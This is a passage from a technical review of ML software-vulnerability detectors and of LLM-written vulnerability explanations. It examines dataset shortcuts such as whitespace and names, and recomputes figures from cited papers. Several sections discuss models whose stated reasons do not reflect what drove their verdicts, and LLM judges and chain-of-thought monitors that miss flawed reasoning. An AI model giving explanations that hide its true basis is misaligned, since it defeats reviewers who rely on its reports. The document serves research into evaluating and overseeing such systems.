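The 62% covers only the hits, so both figures could in principle be correct. For that to happen, the 118 misses would have to contain at least half of all the vulnerable lines in the test set, or about eight times as many per function as the hits, and every vulnerable line that LineVul could see would need a positive total. It is much more likely that one of the figures is wrong or describes something else, such as the missed functions only.

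If the 69% figure were correct, it would be a more serious finding than the one in the abstract. LineVul caught 89% of the vulnerable functions, so many of its correct predictions would be for functions whose flaw was missing from its input.

Other counts suggest that truncation matters, but less than this. *StagedVulBERT* (2024) found that 61% of BigVul's vulnerable functions fit within 512 tokens. Pintore and colleagues, whose test set also had 1,055 vulnerable functions, counted 426 that were too long for the model. If it was the same test set, LineVul caught at least 308 of those 426, even if all 118 of its misses were long functions. In that case, truncation doesn't usually lead to a miss. One could test the diagnosis by comparing the miss rate for functions whose vulnerable lines are all within the limit with the rate for those whose vulnerable lines are all beyond it.

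The LongCoder experiment is consistent with the diagnosis, since recall on the original data rose from 0.88 to 0.93, with roughly 50 more vulnerable functions detected. But LongCoder also differs from CodeBERT in its architecture and pre-training. *StagedVulBERT* provides a better-controlled comparison by using one architecture with three input limits. The F1 scores below are averages over eight test sets.

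| Input limit (tokens) | Vulnerable functions that fit completely | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 61% | 0.789 |
| 1,024 | 79% | 0.826 |
| 2,048 | 90% | 0.855 |

Longer inputs clearly help on this dataset. They may help because they include the flaw, but they also include more comments, formatting and anything else that differs between the classes.

On the cleaned data, LongCoder brought no gain, and recall fell by a point. One harmless explanation is that removing the comments shortened the functions, so more of them fit within 512 tokens. Another possibility is that the extra input had mainly helped LongCoder use features that the cleaning removed. Counting the vulnerable lines beyond that limit before and after cleaning would help decide between the two.

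### Whether cleaning improved the detector or the test

Al Debeyan and colleagues trained each model ten times and report a *p*-value of 0.0019 for the gain from cleaning. This is practically the lowest value their test can produce with ten pairs of runs, and it means that the cleaned version did better in every pair. Chance differences between training runs therefore can't explain the gain, but a change in the test set can, because it affects all ten runs.

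Cleaning dropped 29% of the vulnerable functions. If the test set lost the same share, it lost about 308 of its 1,055 vulnerable functions, leaving 747. At a recall of 0.95, a detector would miss about 37 of those, 81 fewer than before. The original LineVul could have reached this recall without retraining if 81 of its 118 misses were among the dropped functions. This is plausible, since a function whose fix changed only comments probably had no flaw to detect.

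Dropping wrongly labelled functions is sensible and improves the test, but it may not improve the detector. Running both the original and the retrained model on both test sets would separate the two effects. The share of vulnerable lines with positive totals rose from 62% to 68%, but this also may not reflect a better detector, because the cleaned dataset has a different set of vulnerable lines.

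The number of dropped functions, 3,184, is surprisingly high. Bian and colleagues compared BigVul's 10,900 vulnerable functions with their patched versions and found only 250 that were identical apart from whitespace. Most of the dropped functions must then have differed from their patched versions only in comments, unless the program that removed the comments also deleted some code. If it did, the cleaned dataset would be missing real vulnerabilities. A manual check of 50 dropped functions would probably show which happened.

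The precision is even harder to explain. If the cleaned test set includes the patched versions, it has roughly 750 clean functions that are nearly identical to vulnerable ones. A precision of 0.98 allows about 15 false alarms, so LineVul would have had to classify at least 98% of the patched functions as safe. When Bian and colleagues trained CodeBERT, the model underlying LineVul, on BigVul with patched versions included, its F1 was 0.57, and it ranked only 60% of the pairs of vulnerable and patched functions correctly.

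The two experiments differ in several ways. Bian and colleagues put all functions from the same fixing commit in either the training data or the test data, so the model could not benefit from having seen a closely related function. They also removed the spaces at the ends of lines, which turn out to matter.

### A shortcut that the explanations did not reveal

According to *StagedVulBERT*, the original LineVul code removed the indentation from BigVul's vulnerable functions but not from the clean ones. A model trained on this data could recognise many vulnerable functions by their missing indentation. Without this step, LineVul's F1 was 0.857, and its precision was still 94% but its recall was only 79%. Al Debeyan and colleagues used LineVul's published materials and obtained nearly the same F1 as the original paper, so their data probably had the same defect.

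*Mitigating fix reversal* reports in an appendix that, in the original BigVul, 59% of the functions changed by fixing commits had trailing spaces, compared with 2.3% of the unchanged functions. A rule that flags every function with a trailing space, ignoring what the code does, would catch about 6,400 of the 10,900 vulnerable functions and raise about 4,100 false alarms among the 177,736 clean ones. Its precision would be 61% and its F1 0.60.

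This explains much of the result in *Multitask-based Evaluation of Open-Source LLM on Software Vulnerability*, where removing leading and trailing spaces from each line drastically reduced LineVul's performance. In that paper's main experiment, which used its own preprocessing, LineVul's F1 was only 0.27.

Al Debeyan and colleagues looked for the causes of LineVul's predictions and found comments, patched functions and the token limit, but not whitespace, which their method made hard to find. Adding up the token scores for a line mixes the scores of its spaces with those of its code, and a person looking at a highlighted line notices the code. Missing indentation also leaves no token to highlight.

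An analyst could add up the scores of whitespace tokens separately before combining the remaining scores by line. This would still fail for missing indentation, so the analyst would have to compare simple properties of the two classes, such as length, indentation and trailing spaces, before looking at any explanation.

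## When a language model writes its own reasons

The whitespace shortcut in BigVul stayed hidden partly because people have to guess which feature of the highlighted lines mattered. A prompted language model can state the cause of a vulnerability in a sentence. But that sentence may be wrong, and even a correct reason may have played no part in the model's verdict.

### Whether the reason is true and whether it mattered

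A model that flags every function containing `strcpy` could still describe the flaw in `greet` correctly. A reader who checked the description against the code would find it true, but would not learn that the model flagged `greet` only because it contains `strcpy`.

In most studies, researchers check only whether the model's stated reason is true. They need just the code, the model's answer and a trusted description of the flaw. To find out whether the reason affected its answer, they have to change something and run the model again, or examine its activations, which companies rarely make available for commercial models.

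Language models generate text one token at a time, so a reason written after the verdict can't have produced it. Reasoning models write their reasoning before the verdict, so that reasoning may or may not influence it.

### Correct verdicts with the wrong cause

*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows an answer by Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a C function that turns a connection's address into text. The model correctly called the function vulnerable but gave a `sprintf` call as the main problem. The real flaw is a `strncpy` call, which the answer described as a partial safeguard and "good practice". `strncpy` limits how many bytes it copies, but it reads past the end of its source if the source is shorter than the limit and has no zero byte at the end. A developer who followed the explanation would probably rewrite the `sprintf` call and leave the flaw in place.

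To measure how often this happens, the researchers used 114 CVEs whose root causes people had verified. They gave ten models the vulnerable and the patched version of each, along with related code such as callers and type definitions. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B, Llama 3.2-3B, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The researchers asked each model whether the code was vulnerable and why, using one prompt that named the type of flaw to look for and one that did not. This produced 4,560 answers. Newer models have since overtaken all ten, so the results describe only the models tested.

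GPT-5 compared each stated cause with the verified one. The researchers then scored the answers by a rule that treats a correct alarm with the wrong cause as a miss:

| Code | Verdict | Stated cause | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | vulnerable | correct | true positive |
| Vulnerable | vulnerable | wrong | false negative |
| Vulnerable | safe | – | false negative |
| Patched | safe | – | true negative |
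| Patched | vulnerable | judged sound | true negative |
| Patched | vulnerable | wrong | false positive |

The fifth row covers answers that describe the fix correctly or raise a different concern. Based on the paper's totals, there are at most 45 of these, so this leniency hardly affects the scores.

The rule can lower a model's scores a lot. In a hypothetical example, a model checks 100 vulnerable functions and their 100 patched versions. It flags 70 of the vulnerable ones but gives the right cause for only 30 of those, and it wrongly flags 40 of the patched ones.

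| | Verdict only | Verdict and cause |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 70 | 30 |
| False negatives | 30 | 70 |
| False positives | 40 | 40 |
| Recall | 70% | 30% |
| Precision | 64% | 43% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

Even the adjusted precision overstates how often a report gives the right cause, because it leaves out the 40 correct alarms with a wrong cause, which now count as misses. A developer who read all 110 reports would find the right cause in only 30 of them, or 27%.

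The real drops were about as large. Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had F1 scores of roughly 0.60 to 0.65 for verdicts alone, but 0.29 to 0.50 when the cause also had to be right. With the basic prompt, Llama 3.1-8B flagged over 80% of the vulnerable functions but gave the right cause for fewer than 10%.

### What the 30.3% includes

GPT-5 judged the reasoning behind 725 of the models' 2,394 correct verdicts (30.3%) to be flawed. The share was 34.6% with the basic prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the flaw type.

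These 2,394 verdicts include correct "safe" verdicts, where there is no vulnerability to locate. Lu and colleagues don't report these separately from correct alarms. If half of the correct verdicts were alarms and only alarms had flawed explanations, 61% of the correct alarms would have had a flawed explanation.

The models were also barely better than guessing. Half of the test functions were vulnerable, and the models answered 2,394 out of 4,560 correctly (52.5%). Many of the correct verdicts may therefore have been lucky guesses, which will often come with bad explanations. A more accurate model could have a much lower share of flawed explanations.

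Two researchers checked 400 of GPT-5's judgements and found that 9% of its "mismatch" labels and 1.5% of its "match" labels were wrong. If these rates apply equally to correct and incorrect verdicts, the 30.3% share falls to 28.6%. But a wrong verdict nearly always comes with a wrong cause, so GPT-5's false "mismatch" labels may be concentrated among the correct verdicts. If all of them were, the share would be about 21%.

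### Twelve ways to reason badly

While checking those answers, the researchers sorted the flawed ones into twelve types:

| Group | Failure types |
|---|---|
| Focus | examines code unrelated to the flaw |
| Understanding the code | misreads how data flows; misreads which paths can run; misreads logic within one function; misreads what happens across functions or in outside systems |
| Logic | ignores evidence against the conclusion; takes a superficial feature for the cause; starts from a false assumption; contradicts itself |
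| Text generation | invents code; builds a far-fetched attack on weak clues; adds generic or repetitive text |

GPT-5 then assigned these types to all 2,846 answers with flawed reasoning. Misread code and faulty logic were the most common problems in every model. For example, DeepSeek-V3 ignored evidence against its conclusion in 109 answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 misread the logic within a function in 66. Invented code was less common. Only a quarter of the 2,846 answers had a correct verdict, so the counts mostly describe answers with wrong verdicts.

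Liu and Gao (2026) reached a somewhat different conclusion in *Trusting the Tool* after reading the answers of another DeepSeek model, deepseek-chat, on 30 pairs from PrimeVul. The model's statements about individual pieces of code were almost always correct, and its errors were omissions and poor judgements. This fits the DeepSeek-V3 result, since ignoring evidence is a kind of omission. A reviewer who checks each sentence of such an answer may find nothing wrong, because the answer's fault is that it leaves something out.

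Lu and colleagues also tested whether models still reason correctly when the code's appearance changes. They took 100 programs from the Juliet suite, removed hints such as comments marking the flaw, and applied edits such as renaming variables and inserting unused code. The average F1 for verdict and cause fell from 0.53 to 0.27 with the basic prompt, and from 0.62 to 0.48 when the prompt included the flaw type. The paper doesn't make clear whether the original versions kept their hints. If they did, removing the hints may account for part of the drop.

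Even the best models reasoned correctly about both the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function in fewer than 30% of pairs. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that a model which identifies a vulnerability fails to understand the fix more than 70% of the time. If a model explains 40 of 100 vulnerable versions correctly, and also explains the fixed version correctly in 28 of those pairs, it misunderstands the fix in 12 of 40 cases, or 30%.

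### Training a model to connect its steps

To reduce unsupported conclusions, Lu and colleagues developed DAGVul, which trains a model to write its reasoning as a directed graph without loops. For `greet`, such a graph could look like this:

1. Fact: `buf` holds 16 bytes.
2. Fact: `strcpy` copies until it reaches a zero byte.
3. Fact: nothing limits the length of `name`.
4. Inference from steps 1, 2 and 3: the copy can run past the end of `buf`.
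5. Conclusion from step 4: vulnerable.

Each inference has to cite the earlier steps it depends on. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 8,157 of these graphs for vulnerable and patched code, and the researchers fine-tuned two models with 8 billion parameters on them. They followed this with reinforcement learning, using the reward

$$R = \omega_1\,\delta_{\text{close}} + \omega_2\,\delta_{\text{final}}$$

The first term rewards a graph in which every chain of steps leads to a conclusion. The second rewards a conclusion that matches the reference, as judged by DeepSeek-R1.

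The test set had 57 vulnerable and 57 patched functions. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B using the basic prompt, and the counts are calculated from the published percentages. One of DAGVul's answers was unusable, so its false alarms are out of 56.

| Training | Flaws found with the right cause | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, step-by-step prompt | 44 | 33 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary text | 49 | 46 | 0.64 |
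| Reinforcement learning on ordinary text | 36 | 31 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuned on graphs | 32 | 12 | 0.63 |
| DAGVul (both steps, on graphs) | 33 | 3 | 0.71 |

DAGVul's main benefit is almost eliminating false alarms, but it finds 11 fewer flaws than the untrained model. With the flaw type in the prompt, the DAGVul version of Llama3.1-Nemo-8B reached an F1 of 0.79, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's best was 0.76. Both gave the right cause for 43 of the 57 flaws, so the difference in F1 comes from Claude's four additional false alarms.

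The reward doesn't depend on whether each step is true or whether the steps led to the verdict. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) show why this matters in *Decodable but Not Faithful*. They trained a model to include in its reasoning claims that a program could check. In a coding task, the claims were correct, but the fluent text around them described unrelated algorithms.

### Giving the model the whole repository

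Some wrong explanations may come from missing context. In *DREA* (2026), Sun and Meng describe a flaw in a Python package that manages drafts of records. Its `publish` method calls `require_permission(identity, "publish")`, so it looks protected. But the check isn't tied to the draft the user wants to publish, and the package's default policy lets any user pass. Seeing the problem requires reading the policy in another file. The fix adds `record=draft` to the check.

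Sun and Meng's system, DREA, has a main model that forms hypotheses about possible flaws and a smaller one that searches the repository for evidence. They tested it on 100 vulnerable Python functions and their patched versions, with GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 as the main model. GPT-4.1 judged whether DREA's explanations for its correct alarms matched the CVE and its fix. These judgements agreed with those of two security researchers in 96% and 94% of 50 cases.

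| Model | Code available | Flaws caught | With a correct reason | Share with a flawed reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | function only | 39 | 23 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | repository | 80 | 36 | 55% |
| GLM-4.7 | function only | 54 | 29 | 46% |
| GLM-4.7 | repository | 59 | 32 | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | function only | 42 | 31 | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | repository | 53 | 36 | 32% |

Given the repository, DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 41 more flaws but correctly explained only 13 more. When the reasoning failed, the models often gave "insufficient input validation" as the reason, whatever the flaw was.

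The shares of 26% to 55% cover only correct alarms, so they are not comparable with the 30.3%. The judge also counted an explanation as flawed if it described a plausible vulnerability other than the documented one. Some of those vulnerabilities may be real, so some explanations counted as flawed may describe the code correctly.

### Putting the reasoning into a form

Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, use this function, slightly shortened here, to show how a wrong explanation can escape notice:

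```c
1  void evict_entry(cache_t *cache, int key) {
2      entry_t *e = cache_lookup(cache, key);
3      if (!e) return;
4      cache_remove(cache, key);  /* removes entry e */
5      if (--e->refs == 0) {
6          free(e->name);
7          free(e);
8      }
9      audit_log("evicted %d: %s", key, e->name);
10 }
```

`refs` counts how many parts of the program still use the entry. If it reaches zero, lines 6 and 7 free the entry's memory, and line 9 then reads the name from the freed memory, which is a use-after-free vulnerability. The comment on line 4 is out of date, because `cache_remove` only deletes the key from an index.

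A language model correctly reported a use-after-free but relied on a misleading code comment to explain it. According to its explanation, line 4 frees the entry and line 5 is the faulty read. A second model, acting as judge, relied on the same comment and accepted the explanation.

The researchers' tool, VERA, makes the model fill in a structured record instead of writing freely. The record lists the relevant pointers and operations, traces how each operation changes the state of the memory, checks the trace against definitions of flaw types, and gives a verdict. For this function, the record would contain the following errors:

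| Line | Model's record | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | frees `e` | leaves `e` allocated |
| 5 | reads freed memory | reads allocated memory |
| 6–7 | missing | may free the name and `e` |
| 9 | missing | reads the name, which may be freed |

A program can find the missing `free` calls by comparing the record with the code's syntax tree. It can also detect that line 4 contains no known operation that frees memory.

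VERA checks each record for eight types of failure. To measure how well the checks work, the researchers inserted known errors into records written by Claude Sonnet 5. The ranges in the table cover five types of vulnerability and, where a language model does the checking, three judge models.

| Failure | Example | Checked by | Inserted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope error | omits a `free` call | program | 53–68% |
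| Outside assumption | trusts a comment about what a function does | language model | 20–100% |
| Wrong change of state | marks memory as freed without a `free` | program | 100% |
| Alias error | frees `p` but treats `q`, which points to the same memory, as valid | language model | 17–100% |
| Incomplete trace | lists an operation but skips it in the trace | program | 59–71% |
| Invented path | refers to an undeclared path | program | 100% |
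| Dead code | relies on code inside `if (0)` | program | 44–91% |
| Inconsistent verdict | finds no violation but concludes "vulnerable" | mostly program | 100% |

The paper's text gives 91.5% for detecting incomplete traces, but no value in its table exceeds 71%. The perfect scores are also weaker evidence than they appear. To test the path check, for example, the researchers inserted references to undeclared paths, which are what the check looks for. A path that the model declares but that doesn't exist in the code would pass.

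### The audit of 64 pairs

Before building VERA, Hu and colleagues had two security experts read free-form explanations by four models for 64 use-after-free vulnerabilities and their patched versions.

| Model | Correct verdicts | Vulnerable functions with the right flaw type | Patched functions flagged | Both versions flagged | Answers with unverifiable claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 16% | 49% | 44% | 19% |
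| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 13% | 38% | 33% | 28% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 3% | 74% | 58% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 13% | 46% | 42% | 34% |

According to the abstract, about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the table contains no such figure. The closest is for Claude Sonnet 5, which cited outside knowledge, such as a known CVE, in 44% of its answers. Of those claims, 61% were wrong, so about 27% of its answers contained wrong citations. Adding the 34% with unverifiable claims gives at most 61% of all its answers, whether correct or not. For the other three models, the same sum gives at most 21% to 28%. The text also reports both versions flagged in up to 80% of pairs, but the highest value in the table is 58%.

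The flaw types are stronger evidence. GPT-5.5's accuracy and false alarms imply that it flagged about 69% of the vulnerable functions, but it identified the flaw as a use-after-free in only 16% of them. So fewer than a quarter of its correct alarms gave the right type of flaw. By the same calculation, the share was 23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 20% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 5% for Gemma. Some of the other alarms may have described the right bug under a different label, or a different real bug.

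### Whether ordinary judges miss 87% of errors

Hu and colleagues then ran VERA on six models: Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemma 4 26B, which had already been in the audit, and Qwen 3.8 27B, GLM-5.3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and Nemotron 3 Nano. They report that an ordinary language-model judge found no reasoning error in 87% of the cases in which VERA's program-based checks found one.

This doesn't fit the paper's table either. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, VERA and the judge both found errors in 32% of cases and disagreed in 61%. Even if VERA alone found an error in every disagreement, the judge would have missed 61 / (61 + 32) = 66% of the errors VERA found. For the other two judge models, the maximums are 59% and 78%.

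The comparison also assumes that VERA is right whenever it reports an error. No one checked a sample of these findings by hand, and some of the errors may be harmless, such as failing to list an operation unrelated to the flaw. The ordinary judge read a free-form explanation, while VERA read a structured record that the model had produced separately, so an error in the record may not have been in the explanation.

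VERA found about as many errors behind correct verdicts as behind wrong ones. For example, 64% of correct verdicts and 59% of incorrect ones were inconsistent with the rest of the record. The researchers conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons. But the errors may mostly reflect how well a model fills in the form, which may have little to do with how it reached the verdict.

The errors also tended to recur after the flaw was removed. The table shows how often the same type of error appeared in the records for both versions of a function, across 777 pairs. The last column shows how often this would be expected if errors in the two versions were unrelated.

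| Error | Figure in the text | Figure in the table | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope error | 51% | 44% | 25% |
| Wrong change of state | 28% | 23% | 15% |
| Inconsistent verdict | 57% | 50% | 38% |

Both sets of figures are well above chance, so the errors probably depend on code that the two versions share. The verdicts also suggest this. All six models wrongly flagged the same 103 safe functions, and VERA found reasoning errors in 98% of those cases. Only 37 vulnerable functions were missed by all six models.

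### How far to trust a judge

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 agreed well with people in the studies by Lu, Sun and their colleagues, but language-model judges can do much worse. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a jury of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1 to grade security analyses by DeepSeek-14B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-70B. The jury was given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, yet it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

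According to one analysis, zero bytes inside a string would make `strlen` underestimate the space that `strcpy` and `strcat` need. But all three functions stop at the first zero byte, so the copied text is exactly as long as the length `strlen` returns. The jury accepted the analysis, but two human reviewers rejected it.

The difference may arise because comparing a stated cause with a verified description is easier than deciding whether a whole analysis is sound. The jury could also choose "partially correct", which it did more than twice as often as the human reviewers. A stricter rubric made the jury reject nearly everything. Adding redundant code can also sway a language-model judge even when the program works the same way, a weakness that Moon and colleagues first showed and *Bias in the Loop* (2026) discusses.

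Checking one claim at a time may help. Liu and Gao gave models false notes, supposedly from an analysis tool, saying that a missing check was present. When they asked deepseek-chat to verify each note separately, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 2% of the true ones. But it also rejected 45% of true warnings, so this method works better for checking claims that code is safe than claims that it is dangerous.

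### Testing whether the reason produced the verdict

If a model writes its reasoning before the verdict, researchers can change a step and see whether the verdict changes. *LIFT* (2025) measures the effect as

$$F(r_i) = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r^{(i)})$$

where *q* is the question, *a* the answer, *r* the original reasoning, and *r*⁽ⁱ⁾ the reasoning with step *i* changed. In the `greet` example, the step "nothing checks the length of `name`" could become "the caller limits `name` to 15 characters". If the probability of "vulnerable" falls from 0.92 to 0.35, the step scores 0.97. If it falls only to 0.90, the score is 0.02, and the model would have reached nearly the same verdict without it.

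A high score shows that the model uses its written reasoning, but perhaps only because it accepts whatever text it is given. Liu and Gao's false notes misled models in this way. When given true notes, deepseek-chat recognised 75% of the vulnerable functions, but only 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. For GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the drop was 19 points.

Changing something other than the model's written reasoning avoids this problem. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), by Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, left the code unchanged and varied the text around it. It tested Llama 4, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 Coder, Mistral 3, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models flagged more of the vulnerable C and C++ functions when asked to find violations of secure coding guidelines than when asked to verify compliance with them. The increase ranged from 6 percentage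 points for Gemini to 30 for Qwen. False alarms rose by about as much, so the change in wording made the models more likely to flag code without making them better at recognising flaws.

If the verdict on a function depends on the wording of the request, an explanation that mentions only the code is incomplete. It may still be partly right, since a missing check could be necessary for the alarm but not sufficient. Shahriar and colleagues limited explanations to ten words, which left little room to mention anything besides the code.

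A model's written reasons sometimes show such influences. In Liu and Gao's experiment, many answers repeated the false assurance as fact. But in *The Silent Judge* (2025), which used question answering and creative writing instead of code, the models' justifications never mentioned the labels that had shifted their verdicts.

Li and colleagues found a direction in DeepSeek-14B's activations that tracked whether its reasoning identified a vulnerability. Removing the variation along this direction changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions (*p* = 0.051). The result is borderline. It also concerns vulnerabilities in general, so it doesn't show that a particular reason, such as an unchecked copy, produced a particular verdict.

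For a single function, editing the code is often the most practical test. In the cache example, the model's explanation depends on an outdated comment, which can be corrected without removing the flaw. If the model then calls the function safe, the comment contributed to the original verdict. If it still reports a use-after-free but now gives line 9 as the cause, it can find the flaw without the comment. If it keeps its verdict but gives another wrong reason, the verdict probably came from something else.

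### Confirming a report by running the code

An agent that can execute code can test its claim that a program has a flaw. It can write an input that should trigger the flaw, compile the program with a tool that detects memory errors, and run it on that input. If the program reads freed memory, it has a bug regardless of how the model found it. Lu and colleagues describe this kind of proof-of-concept exploit as a final stage after detection and analysis.

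An exploit can work even if it is built on a misidentified root cause, although Lu and colleagues argue that such an exploit can't be valid. If a report on `greet` names `printf` as the problem and suggests trying a very long name, the long name will still overflow the buffer at `strcpy`. The crash confirms that the function is vulnerable, even though the report gives the wrong reason. Hu and colleagues likewise distinguish between confirming a bug and checking the reasoning behind the report.

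Running the code can still test the stated cause if the agent chooses inputs for which the right and wrong explanations predict different results. For the cache function, two runs are enough:

| `refs` before the call | If line 4 frees the entry, as the model claimed | If lines 6–7 free it, as the code does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | error at line 5 | error at line 9 |
| 2 | error at line 5 | no error |

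An agent that only checks whether the program fails in the first run would count the report as confirmed. But the line number of that error already contradicts the explanation, and the second run rules the explanation out. The agent can also test the explanation with a patch. If it repairs the stated cause and the same input still triggers the error, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

As with fuzzing, a run without an error doesn't prove the code safe. The flaw in `publish`, for example, causes no memory error. To expose it, an agent would have to log in as one user and try to publish another user's draft.

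None of these runs shows whether the stated reason produced the verdict, since the program behaves the same way whatever led the model to flag it. A team that only wants to fix the bug may not need to know. But one confirmed bug is weak evidence of how the model will do on the next function, where a shortcut that happened to give the right answer here could make it miss a flaw.

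## Changing the data or the model after a diagnosis

The right repair depends on the cause of the error. For example, more training examples won't help a detector whose input ends before the flaw begins. If the detector has instead learned to recognise variable names, lengthening its input won't fix the problem. The table lists a change for each cause and a test that could show the change didn't work.

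| Diagnosed cause | Change | Test of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates in training and test data | remove them after preprocessing, and split the data by project | compare the old and new models on projects that neither saw in training |
| Wrong labels | apply stricter labelling rules and check a sample by hand | run both models on the same hand-checked functions |
| Shortcut in style or names | normalise the code, or train on flaw-preserving edits | change the feature in ways not used in training; the prediction should stay the same |
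| No patched twins in the training data | add patched versions, and keep ordinary clean functions | count the real pairs in which both predictions are correct |
| Input too short | use a model with a longer input | compare miss rates for flaws inside and beyond the old limit |
| Callers missing | add callers and type definitions to the input | give the same function a safe and an unsafe caller; the prediction should differ |
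| Representation drops needed information | keep sizes, conditions or whatever is missing | convert a vulnerable function and its fix; the two inputs should differ |

### Duplicates and wrong labels

*VISION* (Egea, Halder and Dutta, 2025) cites earlier audits that found wrong labels on 20–71% of entries in several vulnerability datasets and duplication rates of 17–99%. Duplicates are the easier problem because a program can find them. It should look for them after preprocessing, because preprocessing can create new ones.

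Correcting wrong labels requires manual review. The sample for review should include some functions chosen at random as well as those where the detector confidently disagrees with the label, because a detector that relies on a shortcut will agree with many wrong labels. For example, if functions with trailing spaces tend to be labelled "vulnerable", the detector will flag a harmless function with trailing spaces. If that function is mislabelled "vulnerable", a review of disagreements alone will miss it.

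Cleaning also tends to change the test set, as it did with BigVul in *Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction*. Testing both models on one fixed, hand-checked set avoids this.

### Shortcuts in names

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Project-Specific Bias in Neural Code Models*, score each word *w* by how strongly it goes with a label *l* and how few projects use it:

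$$\text{Cond-Idf}(w, l) = p(l \mid w)\,\log\frac{N}{n_w}$$

*N* is the number of projects and *n*_w is the number that contain the word. With 700 projects, a variable name that occurs in 5 of them, and in vulnerable functions 90% of the time, scores 0.9 × ln(700/5) = 4.4. A call that occurs in 500 projects, and in vulnerable functions 60% of the time, scores 0.2. Words with high scores help predict labels within these projects but probably not elsewhere.

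The researchers explained a CodeBERT detector's predictions with integrated gradients. In 48% of the test functions, the three highest-scoring tokens were all names that developers made up. Such names account for 52% of the vocabulary. If they also accounted for 52% of the tokens in the code, three random tokens would all be such names about 14% of the time.

Rahman, Ceka and colleagues tested how names affect detection by editing them in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* (2024). Random renaming left CodeBERT's F1 on Devign at 0.61, but F1 fell to 0.52 when they gave vulnerable functions the names common in clean training functions, and vice versa. On BigVul, the same targeted renaming lowered F1 from 0.36 to 0.21, and inserting dead code with calls typical of the opposite class lowered it to 0.10. Random edits can therefore miss a shortcut that targeted edits expose.

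Their main example is an FFmpeg function that allocates memory, frees it if initialisation fails, and otherwise returns it. CodeBERT gave the function a 0.95 probability of being vulnerable, which fell to 0.23 after renaming. The paper calls the function a memory leak, but a function that returns newly allocated memory is supposed to let its caller free it. The label may well be wrong, in which case the renaming led CodeBERT to the correct answer. The drop in probability is still evidence that names affected CodeBERT's prediction.

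### Causal training

To remove the influence of names and calls, Rahman and colleagues developed CausalVul, which changes both training and prediction:

1. Take the detector's final representation *R* of a function *x*.
2. Find or construct another function *x'* with the same label and many of the same names or calls, and take a representation *M* of it from the model's fourth layer, where simple features such as names tend to be prominent.
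3. Train a small classifier to predict the label from *R* and *M* together. The aim is for the classifier to get its information about names from *M*.
4. To classify a new function, combine its *R* with the *M* of 40 random training functions and average the predictions.

The average estimates

$$P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = \sum_M P(Y \mid R, M)\,P(M)$$

where *Y* is the label. If the classifier gets its information about names only from *M*, averaging over unrelated functions cancels it out. But *R* also contains the function's names, and nothing forces the classifier to ignore them there. The method also assumes that *R* contains the real cause of the vulnerability, and Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they are not sure it does.

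The table shows F1 for UniXcoder, which had the largest gains. It uses the best CausalVul variant in each row, which makes the method look slightly better than it is. The last column is calculated from the approximate share of vulnerable functions.

| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary training | CausalVul | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | Devign | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Devign | Devign with misleading calls | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
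| Devign | BigVul | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| BigVul | BigVul | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| BigVul | BigVul with misleading names and calls | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| BigVul | Devign | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.65 |

The paper's reported improvement of up to 200% on the other dataset is a rise in F1 from 0.07 to 0.21. Flagging every function would score three times the higher figure, and F1 can rise simply because a detector flags more functions. Rahman and colleagues found that predicted probabilities for vulnerable Devign functions increased overall, but that would also happen if the model had begun assigning higher probabilities to all code. Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate would show whether the model had become better at distinguishing vulnerable functions from the rest.

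### Contrastive training

Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Coca*, instead train a graph-based detector to give a function and its flaw-preserving edits similar representations. They use six kinds of edit, such as renaming, turning `for` loops into `while` loops, and swapping the two branches of an `if` while reversing its condition. Each function gets about three of them. The loss for function *i* is

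$$L_i = -\log\frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_{j(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_{a \ne i}\exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

where *z* is a function's representation, *j*(*i*) is the edited version of function *i*, and *a* runs over all the other functions in the training batch, including the edited version. The constant τ is 0.07, which makes small differences count. Suppose `greet` has a similarity of 0.9 to its edited version and 0.8 to each of two unrelated functions. The loss is then 0.39. If the similarity to the edited version drops to 0.7, the loss rises to 2.2.

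A second term pulls together all functions with the same label. After this stage, the researchers freeze the representation and train a classifier on it. They tested the method on 335,671 functions from five merged datasets. The table shows F1 in percent.

| Training | Devign | ReVeal | DeepWukong |
|---|---|---|---|
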